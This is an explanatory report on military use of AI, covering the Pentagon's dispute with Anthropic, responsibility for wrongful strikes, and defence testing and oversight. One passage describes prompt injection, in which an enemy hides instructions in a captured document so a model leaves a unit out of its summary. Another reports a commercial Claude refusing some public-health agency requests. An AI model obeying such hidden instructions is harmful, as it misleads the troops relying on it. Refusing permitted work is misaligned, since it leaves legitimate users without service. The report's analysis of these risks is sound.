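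Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon soon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Michael had set out the reasons in a four-page memo, arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, had sought a role in approving operations, and had become hostile in the press. Yet on 4 March he was still negotiating contract language with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

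### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond first. It also held that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

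The government had by then largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. The company can't see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or switch off a model after delivering it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the other law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The vote was 2–1. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude posed a security risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States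 Department of War* says the majority also thought weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the judges had already disagreed at a hearing in May. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the decision "a spectacular overreach".

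Unpredictability alone is a weak reason to exclude one company, because Jensen and colleagues found it in every model they tested. The Pentagon has a better argument about future models. Anthropic can't change a model the military already has, but it trains every replacement, and a replacement might refuse tasks the old one performed. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign of malice or negligence. Similar refusals during a battle could be serious whatever their cause, but testing could catch many of them. The Pentagon would need to run the same tests on every supplier's models.

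On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, arguing that it leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, as Vincent reported for DefenseScoop in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

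### The companies replacing Anthropic

The Pentagon moved to replace Anthropic without waiting for the courts. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. In September it expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic's court victory in California did not prevent this, because even the court that ruled in its favour said the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

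If officials have followed Hegseth's order, the replacement contracts allow any lawful use. OpenAI's agreement reportedly also included a "safety layer". In principle, software that blocks certain requests is a stronger limit than a contractual promise, but its strength depends on what it blocks and who can switch it off. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

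Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April, according to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA began using the company's Mythos model, which Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity.

### Who should decide what a model may do

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the Pentagon and decline its business. But it argues that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses.

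This worry has some basis in the negotiations. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. That would be absurd during a missile attack. The meaning of "lethal autonomous warfare" is also unclear. It might include a Patriot battery in automatic mode, which armies have used for decades. A military with eight AI suppliers could face eight different definitions.

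In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that work without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The immediate disagreement was therefore mostly about who decides how the military can use the models. But Parnell's statement isn't binding, and a later defence secretary could want something different.

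Anthropic's best argument is that a use can be lawful but unsafe. DoD Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" could include putting a model in a weapon before anyone has shown it is reliable enough. The developer may know most about how its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from that knowledge and were not meant to second-guess military operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. But a developer can be wrong about its model, and it has a commercial interest in appearing responsible.

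Anthropic and its critics agree that the company may refuse to sell and that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere, but they disagree about whether the government may also punish a company for refusing. The number of good suppliers also matters. One refusal has little effect on the military if seven other companies offer similar models. But if one company's model is far better than the rest, its terms give it something close to a veto over military policy, which strengthens the government's case for overriding them.

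### What the public can check

Neither arrangement lets the public see much. Anthropic's prohibitions were contract terms that the company could not enforce technically. If a unit had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have found out. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the limits depend on how government lawyers interpret the law, and their interpretation may be secret. Much of what the public knows about the negotiations over Claude, including the emails between Amodei and Michael, came out only because the talks failed and the dispute went to court.

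The Pentagon could publish the clauses that restrict how it may use each model without revealing any operation. It could also show a sample of prompts to an inspector who doesn't report to the units using the model. Claude Gov already gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic can't see, and other suppliers' models could do the same. Nobody could read every prompt, so the inspector could begin with those that have the highest scores.

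## Who is accountable when an integrated system contributes to wrongful harm

Who must answer when a strike wrongly kills people depends partly on the kind of responsibility. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame, and criminal responsibility concerns whether a court can convict them, which usually requires proof of what they knew or intended. An organisation, such as an intelligence agency or a software company, is responsible for explaining and correcting its failures and disciplining its staff. A state is responsible under international law for unlawful acts by its armed forces and owes reparation for them.

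One strike can involve some forms of accountability and not others. Suppose an officer carefully checks a target against a map that an agency should have corrected years ago. The officer may deserve no blame and have committed no crime, while the agency has to explain why it left the map uncorrected and the state may owe the victims compensation.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that machines can cause harm for which nobody is morally responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument about learning machines in general, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar one about autonomous weapons. It has three premises:

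1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody has enough control or foresight over what a learning machine does.
3. The machine itself can't bear responsibility.

It follows that nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines cause.

Matthias bases the first premise on how people ordinarily assign blame for accidents with machines. A manufacturer specifies how a device will behave, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

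One of his examples supporting the second premise is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The lift also learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes to improve.

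Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden. He argues that its designers are not responsible if they warned the military of this risk, or if the decision came from what the machine had learned since they built it. The officer who launched it didn't make the decision either. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to answer for what they do.

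The third premise depends on what counts as punishment. Sparrow thinks punishing a machine would require it to suffer in a way that people took seriously. A machine capable of that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person's life at risk.

Sparrow argues that respect for an enemy requires somebody to answer for each decision to kill, so it is wrong to use weapons that typically make this impossible. Matthias, however, thinks society can't realistically give up learning machines and calls for new moral and legal practices to deal with the gap in responsibility.

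### Objections to the three premises

People can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing exactly what will happen. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that someone who hands a learner driver the keys and lets them drive off alone is negligent whether or not they could predict the crash. They also reject the comparison with child soldiers, because nobody seriously doubts that Joseph Kony, who leads the Lord's Resistance Army, is responsible for killings by the children it abducted and armed. A commander who deploys a weapon knowing its behaviour is hard to predict seems responsible in the same way.

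Sparrow anticipated this objection. He accepts that an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, but thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different. That difference shows that the commander didn't choose the particular victims, but the decision to launch may still have been blameworthy. The commander has a better excuse if the supplier promised one error in a hundred attacks and the true rate was one in ten, but then much of the responsibility belongs to whoever provided or accepted the false figure.

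Another response is to assign responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous system does. This would be fairer than choosing a culprit afterwards, and a general whose career depended on the system would have good reason to test it. This arrangement guarantees that somebody will answer for the harm, but that person may have done nothing wrong.

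The second premise applies best to machines that keep learning while in use. Many military models stay the same until somebody installs a new version, so testers can measure how often each version fails. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. However, people often accept responsibility on the basis of statistics, for example when they sell drugs with rare side effects.

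Simpson and Müller base their account of responsibility on cases like bridges and drugs. They use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system must be, given its benefits, its costs and who bears the risk. If a bridge built for 5-ton vehicles collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible, but if it collapses because the engineers put too much sand in the concrete, the engineers are. One bad reaction doesn't show whether a drug meets its standard, so regulators have to count reactions across many patients.

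A military could do the same with attacks. Suppose it accepts at most one wrong attack in a hundred. A single wrong attack would be weak evidence of a fault, but 12 in 500 would be strong evidence, because a system that met the standard would do that badly only about once in every 200 sets of 500 attacks. Somebody has to set the limit and count the wrong attacks, which Simpson and Müller consider a public duty.

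They accept that a smaller gap would remain. If the heaviest rain in 300 years destroys a well-built bridge, there may be nobody to blame. In their view, the maker of a properly tested drug is responsible for its rare side effects but not to blame for them. A well-tested weapon could likewise kill the wrong person without anyone being at fault.

The third premise is the hardest to dispute for existing systems, though it also has critics. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the assumption that machines can't be suitable subjects of punishment. Even if some future machine could be, punishing it would not excuse the people who chose to use it.

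The responsibility gap is most plausible for a weapon that keeps learning in the field, and much less plausible for a fixed model whose errors someone could have measured.

### When a person did decide

In Sparrow's main example, no human chose to bomb the surrendering soldiers. When an integrated system recommends targets, an officer usually approves each strike, so at least one person is an obvious candidate for blame. Sparrow briefly considers a case like this, in which a fighter pilot's display uses AI to mark aircraft as friend or foe. He asks whether the pilot is still responsible for a decision based on a wrong marking.

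Accountability for such systems is hard to assign because many people contribute and each sees only part of what happens. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands". Dorsey observes that people tend to treat errors in decision-support systems as non-critical because they expect human oversight to correct them. An engineer may then rely on the officer to catch mistakes that the officer assumes the engineer has prevented.

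The law puts the duty to take precautions on the people who plan or decide on an attack, but Anna Rosalie Greipl argues for the Lieber Institute that control is spread over a system's whole life, from the decision to invest in it to the evaluation after its use. Her account better describes how errors arise, but it also makes it easier for everyone to claim that someone else made the important decision. An investigator still has to establish what each person knew and could have changed.

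### The moral crumple zone

One danger is that blame falls on the last person to touch the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the person.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a critical water level, and the operators inferred it from a tank whose reading was misleading. Managers had also let a recurring filter problem continue instead of shutting down the reactor.

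She tells a similar story about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that model.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate the pattern, so they show that it exists but not how common it is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents, when a story about the cause forms before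 an investigation is under way.

Experiments about cars give her idea some support. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), 250 people read about a car that crashed after its driver failed to take over when the car suddenly asked. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the driver's responsibility an estimated 65 points higher than the vehicle's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's. They recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but didn't shift any blame to the vehicle or manufacturer, even when the driver's mind had simply wandered.

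Sharing control with a human can also reduce the blame a machine receives. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), people gave a fully autonomous car a blame score of about 76 out of 100 for a crash. When a human shared control and also failed to prevent the crash, the machine's score fell to about 60 or 49, depending on which had the main driving role. But when only one made a mistake, people blamed the one at fault about equally whether it was the human or the machine. This suggests that people could blame targeting software less for an error if the approving officer also missed it.

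By contrast, participants in a newer experiment, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), judged the developer more blameworthy than either the human user or the AI. The user's average blame score was 62, close to the AI's 59. The crumple zone is therefore a real tendency, but it depends on the story people hear, including whether that story has a developer who could have acted differently.

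All three experiments asked people about hypothetical cases, and none tested how a military assigns blame after a strike. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) cites the 2015 US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, as an example of a military crumple zone. It objects that the military punished personnel while nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the combination of people and technology that led to the tragedy. The example fits only partly, because the 16 people disciplined included a general. None of them faced criminal charges. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the Pentagon cleared the crew. In wartime, a military may protect both the operator and the system, leaving nobody to take the blame.

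### What command responsibility requires

"Command responsibility" has a broad and a narrow meaning. Assaad and Dorsey use it broadly when they write that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets whatever technology they use. In the narrow sense, it is a criminal law doctrine under which a commander can be guilty because of crimes subordinates committed. A commander who orders an unlawful attack is liable for the order, so prosecutors need the doctrine mainly when the commander failed to act.

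The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) and the case law of earlier tribunals set similar requirements for holding a commander responsible. The commander must have had authority over the people who committed the crime, must have known or had reason to know about it, and must have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. A crime must also have occurred, and this requirement is probably the greatest obstacle when software contributed to the harm.

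Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is usually liable only if a subordinate committed a crime. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, although some tribunals have accepted recklessness. An officer who honestly believes an AI system's false label doesn't intend to attack civilians, and software has no criminal intent. An officer who approved targets without caring whether they were civilian would be easier to prosecute, but that attitude would be hard to prove from a few mouse clicks.

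A commander's authority over an officer in their own unit is simple to prove. The test is effective control, the practical ability to prevent or punish what subordinates do. A model isn't a subordinate, and its engineers probably work for a company whose staff the commander can't give orders to. The commander may therefore have full authority over an officer who relied on the model's error but none over the people who caused it.

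To convict a military commander for subordinates' crimes, the ICC requires that the commander knew or "should have known" about them. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information that would have put the commander on notice. Knowing that all models make mistakes is surely too general to meet either standard. Even a report that a model often mistakes water trucks for army trucks gives notice of a technical fault, not of a crime. The case against the commander would be much stronger if the commander had also been told that officers had read the report and were still approving the same kind of target.

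The last element is a failure to take measures within the commander's power. A commander can suspend a model, slow the pace of strikes or refer an officer for prosecution, but can't discipline software or rewrite it. Courts may also consider how far the commander was from the events. In 2018 ICC appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the limits on what a remote commander could do.

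The United States is not a member of the ICC, and its military courts usually try American personnel for offences under US military law. Those offences include dereliction of duty, which can be committed through negligence. A court-martial could therefore convict an officer who carelessly skipped a required check, even if nobody had committed a war crime.

### The state and its suppliers

A state can be responsible without any individual being guilty. Under Additional Protocol I and customary law, it is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do in that role. Investigators don't have to show which official failed, only that the forces as a whole broke a rule, such as the duty to take feasible precautions. If one office knew that a building had become a school and another office bombed it, their failure to communicate doesn't excuse the state. However, if the forces made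 every feasible check and still made a mistake, they may not have broken the law.

This responsibility is hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and foreign governments are largely immune from suits in national courts. Iran took the United States to the court over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. The two governments settled in 1996, nearly eight years after the attack, so the court never ruled on who was at fault. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

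Suing the company that supplied the software is also difficult, at least in the United States. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for negligence but excludes claims that arise from the military's combat activities in wartime. Contractors have argued that the same exclusion protects them. An appeals court accepted this argument in 1992, when it dismissed a suit that relatives of the airliner's passengers had brought against the government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis system. The case is among the closest US precedents for a claim over faulty targeting software.

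Contractors have a second defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine who drowned in a crashed helicopter because its escape hatch opened outwards. A supplier can avoid liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. These conditions are harder to apply to a machine-learning model than to a hatch, because a government can't specify how a model will label every truck.

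The Supreme Court narrowed military contractors' protection from lawsuits on 22 April 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* summarises the case, in which a suicide bomber wounded the soldier Winston Hencely on a US base in Afghanistan in 2016. The bomber worked for the contractor Fluor, which Hencely sued for negligence under South Carolina law. The Court let the suit go ahead by six votes to three, according to Miller Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* (2026).

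The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) explains that the combat exclusion could block a state-law claim only if the contractor's conduct "can fairly be treated as the military's own conduct or decision". Fluor had allegedly violated the military's instructions. The dissenters, led by Justice Samuel Alito, worried that such suits could interfere with wartime decisions and foreign affairs, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Supreme Court allows wounded veteran's lawsuit against Texas-based company to move forward*.

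The ruling could matter for software suppliers, although it wasn't about software. If the military chose a low confidence threshold and the model then nominated the wrong building, the supplier would have a good defence because the threshold was the military's decision. The defence would be much weaker if the supplier had installed an update that the military hadn't approved. FBT Gibbons' *No Blanket Immunity on the Battlefield* notes that the Court also distinguished between buying equipment, as in *Boyle*, and paying for services. A contract for targeting software can include both, because the supplier delivers a product and then keeps changing it.

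Foreign victims would still have to show which version of the software the military used and how it contributed to the strike. The evidence is likely to be classified or a trade secret, and Human Rights Watch lists both kinds of secrecy as obstacles to a remedy. It also points out that UN principles on business and human rights make companies responsible for addressing harm linked to their products. Those principles aren't binding, so victims can't sue under them.

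### One strike and five contributors

In this invented case, a building at the edge of a town was an army fuel depot until two years ago. It now distributes drinking water, but the target database still lists it as a depot. The database office is supposed to review each entry once a year, and its review of this one is 14 months overdue.

A week before the strike, the supplier updates the model that recognises vehicles. Its engineers have tested the new version on 900 army fuel tankers and 100 civilian water tankers.

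| Version | Army tankers right | Water tankers right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 89% |
| New | 880 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 94% |

The model now gets 40 of the 100 water tankers wrong, up from 10, but the release note includes only the rise in overall accuracy from 89 to 94 per cent. The military office that handles updates reads the note and installs the new version.

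The model then labels a water tanker outside the building as an army fuel tanker. The system matches it with the depot entry and gives the site a score of 96, above the 90 needed for nomination. The score would have been 80 with the old model, or 60 without the outdated entry. An officer with 90 seconds to decide sees the label, the match and the score, and approves the strike, which kills eleven people. A drone could have looked at the building again within ten minutes.

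| Participant | What they knew | What they could have done | Duty | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database office | The entry was overdue for review | Review it or mark it as out of date | Internal rules on target data | The entry's review history |
| Supplier | The update misread 40 of 100 water tankers | Report this or hold back the update | The contract, and possibly negligence law | Test results by vehicle type; the release note |
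| Office that installed the update | Only the overall accuracy | Ask for results by vehicle type | Military testing rules | The acceptance report |
| Approving officer | The label, match and score, but not the entry's age | Wait for the drone or refuse | Feasible steps to verify the target | A copy of the screen; time spent; requests made |
| Commander | Officers had 90 seconds per target | Add officers or reduce the number of targets | Precautions in planning attacks | The order that set the pace; warnings received |

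Each of the five could probably have prevented all 11 deaths, so it makes little sense to hold the officer responsible for only a fifth of them. Shares of responsibility for an outcome don't have to add up to 100 per cent. But the five are not equally to blame. The supplier's engineers had the most specific warning and didn't share it. The commander set a pace that made a ten-minute check abnormal, even though the target was a building and couldn't move. The officer could have waited for the drone, but had the least reason to suspect anything.

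Convictions for a war crime are unlikely, because nobody knew that the building was civilian. But the state probably broke its duty to take precautions, because its own office had neglected the entry and its forces skipped a feasible check. The supplier might struggle to use the *Boyle* defence, since it had failed to disclose a danger that it knew about.

An investigation might still examine only the officer's role. The approval log contains a name and a time, while the results for water tankers are in a company's files. If investigators can obtain only the log, the officer can become a crumple zone even if nobody is looking for a scapegoat. Requiring better records could therefore affect who is blamed as well as whether anyone is.

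The assessment could change if one of the engineers had emailed the commander's headquarters two days before the strike to warn about water tankers. Investigators would then need to know who had opened the email. If the commander read it and changed nothing, the case for personal blame, and perhaps for a charge of dereliction, would be much stronger. If it sat unread in a shared inbox, the failure would be mainly the organisation's.

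In a different version of the case, nobody is at fault. Suppose the database office had reviewed the entry the day before, the supplier had reported its results in full, and the officer had waited for the drone. Suppose also that the army had moved out overnight, the first water tankers had no markings, and nothing in the new images looked civilian. This would be the kind of harm without blame that Simpson and Müller describe, and an honest investigation might find nobody responsible. The state could still pay the families, as the United States did after the airliner.

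## Oversight inside defence organisations: testing, legal review and investigation

Most of the mistakes behind the hypothetical strike on the water depot, such as the supplier's incomplete release note, happened before the officer saw the target. Defence organisations have internal checks that are supposed to catch such mistakes. They test a system, review its legality and assess its security before use, and investigate if it harms civilians. These checks developed around equipment that stays much the same for years, but the parts of an integrated AI system can change every few weeks.

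### Testing before fielding

Defence organisations use test and evaluation to establish whether a system works and is safe enough to field. Operational testing, the most demanding kind, determines whether ordinary troops can use the system in realistic conditions. In the United States, the armed services run most of these tests, and a small Pentagon office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation supervises the important ones. CBS News reports that Congress created the office in 1983 to get an independent view of how weapons performed in the field. Under 10 U.S.C. § 139, the president must choose the director without regard to party and must tell Congress the reasons for any dismissal.

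*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) explains that the office's manual on testing AI divides the work into three stages. Testers examine the model alone, then the model connected to the rest of the system, and finally the whole system in operation. For the truck, the first stage would measure how often the model mislabels vehicles. The second would check that a correct label is attached to the right truck on the map, and the third would check whether a tired officer notices a wrong label. The test data must be independent of the contractor's training data, because a model can score well on examples it was trained on.

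Testers can present their results as an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is trustworthy enough for a specific range of situations. An assurance case based on tests on desert roads only weakly supports using the same model in a port city. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, says the services have no common standard for how much evidence is enough, so one service's certification does not count in another. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force model that monitors aircraft engines, it would evaluate the model from scratch. Some repetition is sensible because a ship is a different environment, but the Navy is not required even to read the Air Force's results.

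### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy has required lawyers to review new weapons since 1974. Only a minority of the protocol's parties are known to have a regular review procedure, and they rarely publish the results.

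The reviewing lawyer asks, among other things, whether a treaty bans the weapon and whether troops can direct it at a specific military target. Range tests largely settle the second question for an artillery shell, but for a weapon that recognises its own targets, the answer depends on error rates that vary with the place, the weather and the enemy's disguises. The law sets no maximum error rate. The lawyer therefore depends heavily on the testers, and the legal opinion can be no more reliable than the test results available when it was written.

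A government may skip legal review of software that only recommends targets if it decides the software isn't a weapon. But the phrase "means or method of warfare" covers more than weapons, and a state could reasonably apply it to software that determines which trucks an officer sees. Even a careful review establishes only that troops can use a system lawfully in the expected conditions, so the commander still has to judge each attack.

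### Security authorisation

The security authorisation that delays new models is formally called an "authority to operate". Courtney estimates that getting one routinely takes three to six months or longer. That is less than the survey cited by Kane and Chaudhry suggests, but far more than Hegseth's 30 days. Clearance for the Army's office network doesn't cover equipment in the field, which needs a separate assessment.

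The process should stop enemies from tampering with a model or its data. An enemy could also attack a language model through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the model will read. For example, a document left behind for US troops to capture might contain an instruction to omit a certain unit from the model's summary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Courtney quotes, acknowledges that attacks on AI are currently more numerous and more powerful than the defences.

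Courtney worries most that security checks and performance tests are done separately. The testing manual does not require a friendly team to attack the model as a formal part of testing. A model could therefore do well on data that no one has manipulated, run on a properly secured network, and still be easy to fool.

### Investigating civilian harm

After a strike, investigators try to establish whether it harmed civilians, what went wrong and whether the victims' families should receive payment. If the strike involved an AI system, their work is also the final stage of testing that system. If testers predict that 2 per cent of target nominations will be wrong and the real figure is 6 per cent, only someone who checks what the missiles hit can discover the error. The US assessments that Airwars read could not provide this feedback because none examined the technology used to identify the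 target.

### Tested in January, changed by April

Suppose a military tests an integrated targeting system in January. In March the supplier replaces the model that recognises vehicles. In April the fusion software, which matches reports from different sensors, starts using a new radar feed, and the officer's screen gets a new layout.

| January test result | After the new model in March | After the new feed and screen in April |
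|---|---|---|
| How often the model mislabels trucks | Out of date | No further change, if the model receives the same images |
| How well the fusion software matches recorded sensor reports | Holds for those recordings, but live reports now carry different labels | Out of date |
| Share of nominations that are wrong | Out of date | Out of date again |
| Share of wrong nominations that reviewers miss | Doubtful, because the new model makes different mistakes | Out of date, because reviewers see a different screen |
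| Resistance to attack | Needs a new test of the model | Needs a new test of the radar connection |
| Whether the missile hits the coordinates it receives | Holds | Holds |

The one result that clearly survives both changes is the missile's accuracy, which is no help if the coordinates are those of a school.

Retesting each part separately would not be enough, because a better part can make the whole system worse. Suppose the system nominates a vehicle as a target whenever the model scores it above 90. The old model gave such scores to 800 of 1,000 army trucks and 20 of 1,000 civilian ones. The new model is better at telling them apart but scores everything higher, so the system now nominates 950 army trucks and 50 civilian ones. If the cutoff were raised to 95, it would nominate 850 army trucks and only 10 civilian ones, better results than the old model's on both counts.

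The number of possible configurations grows quickly as components are added. A system with five components, each in three versions, has 243 configurations. At three days per test, testing them all would take about two years, and a sixth component, also in three versions, would raise that to six years.

Testers don't need to test all 243 configurations. If every unit makes the same updates in the same order, one at a time, ten updates separate the oldest system from the newest, so only 11 configurations ever exist. Many more can exist when commands update on their own schedules, or when users can switch between models, as they can in Maven. Even then, testers can choose configurations so that each version of a component is tested with every version of each other component at least once. For this system, 11 well-chosen tests are enough to do that and would take 33 days, but they could miss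 a fault that appears only when three particular versions are combined.

Retesting software alone takes much less time than retesting it together with the people who use it. To tell fairly reliably whether an update has raised the share of wrong nominations from 2 to 4 per cent, testers need about 1,100 cases for each version. A computer can probably run 1,100 recorded images through a model in minutes, but officers reviewing 1,100 nominations at ten minutes each need about 183 hours. Automated tests can therefore keep up with frequent updates, but the tests that include people, which are the ones that would show whether human oversight still works, probably can't.

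A military could save some of that time by running the new version alongside the old one on live data, without showing the new version's nominations to the officers who approve strikes. If the two versions disagreed on 3 per cent of 5,000 detections a day, analysts would have 150 cases a day to examine. Those cases would show what the update changed, but not the mistakes that both versions make.

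### "Blockers" and waivers

The January 2026 strategy calls for frequent changes to systems. The Department of War wants suppliers to build them so that it can replace components at "commercial velocity", using other companies' parts and without the main contractor's help. This keeps the department from depending on one supplier, but it may also mean that no company has tested the combination of components in use or will take responsibility for it.

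In the same strategy, Hegseth tells officials to "eliminate blockers to data sharing", and then lists security authorisation, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and "other policies that inhibit" fast experimentation and fielding. The last item makes it more likely that he sees testing rules as blockers themselves, although grammatically he could be asking officials to remove obstacles to testing.

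He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, under the under secretary for research and engineering, with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". The board can't waive laws such as *10 U.S.C. § 4171*, which bars a major weapon from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed its initial operational tests. That law suits tanks and aircraft, but it probably doesn't apply to a new model on an existing software platform, which has no production line. The rules that do apply, including the AI testing manual and DoD Directive 3000.09, are mostly Pentagon policy, and the strategy's wording seems to let the board waive at least parts of them. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

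The Pentagon is still writing new safeguards. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect in September. Pentagon organisations must check that each AI-enabled capability meets its performance benchmarks before deployment, and must keep monitoring it afterwards. A human must approve any AI-generated code change that affects safety or security. These requirements are sensible, but they are not set by statute.

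Courtney proposes a compromise that matches checks to risk. Office tools such as chatbots would get a 72-hour automated review. Tools that support a mission, such as aids for intelligence analysis, would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them. Targeting systems and autonomous weapons would go through the full process. This is a good way to ration scarce testers, but a tool's category can change when it is connected to other systems. A program that summarises intelligence could qualify for the 15-day review, but would need the full process once it was connected to the target list. Officials would therefore have to classify tools by where their output goes, and reconsider the classification whenever they added a connection.

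### Whether delay or haste costs more lives

The Pentagon argues for faster approval because a useful tool can't protect anyone until it is approved. Hegseth wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Laboratory tests also can't reproduce a real enemy, so some faults appear only in use, and a team that releases updates quickly can fix them sooner.

Critics answer that faulty equipment also kills people. The test office's own staff warned that losing so many experts increases the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

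The Iraq war is the best-known evidence that delay can be deadly. Marines there asked for about 1,200 mine-resistant trucks in February 2005, but the Pentagon did not buy them in large numbers until 2007, while roadside bombs kept killing troops in lighter vehicles. Robert Gates, the defence secretary who sped up the purchase, credited the trucks with saving many lives. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan later disputed this, finding that the trucks protected troops no better than much cheaper vehicles with medium armour. If they are right, the harmful delay was in moving troops out of the most lightly protected vehicles, and comparing the alternatives might have revealed a quicker and cheaper way to do that.

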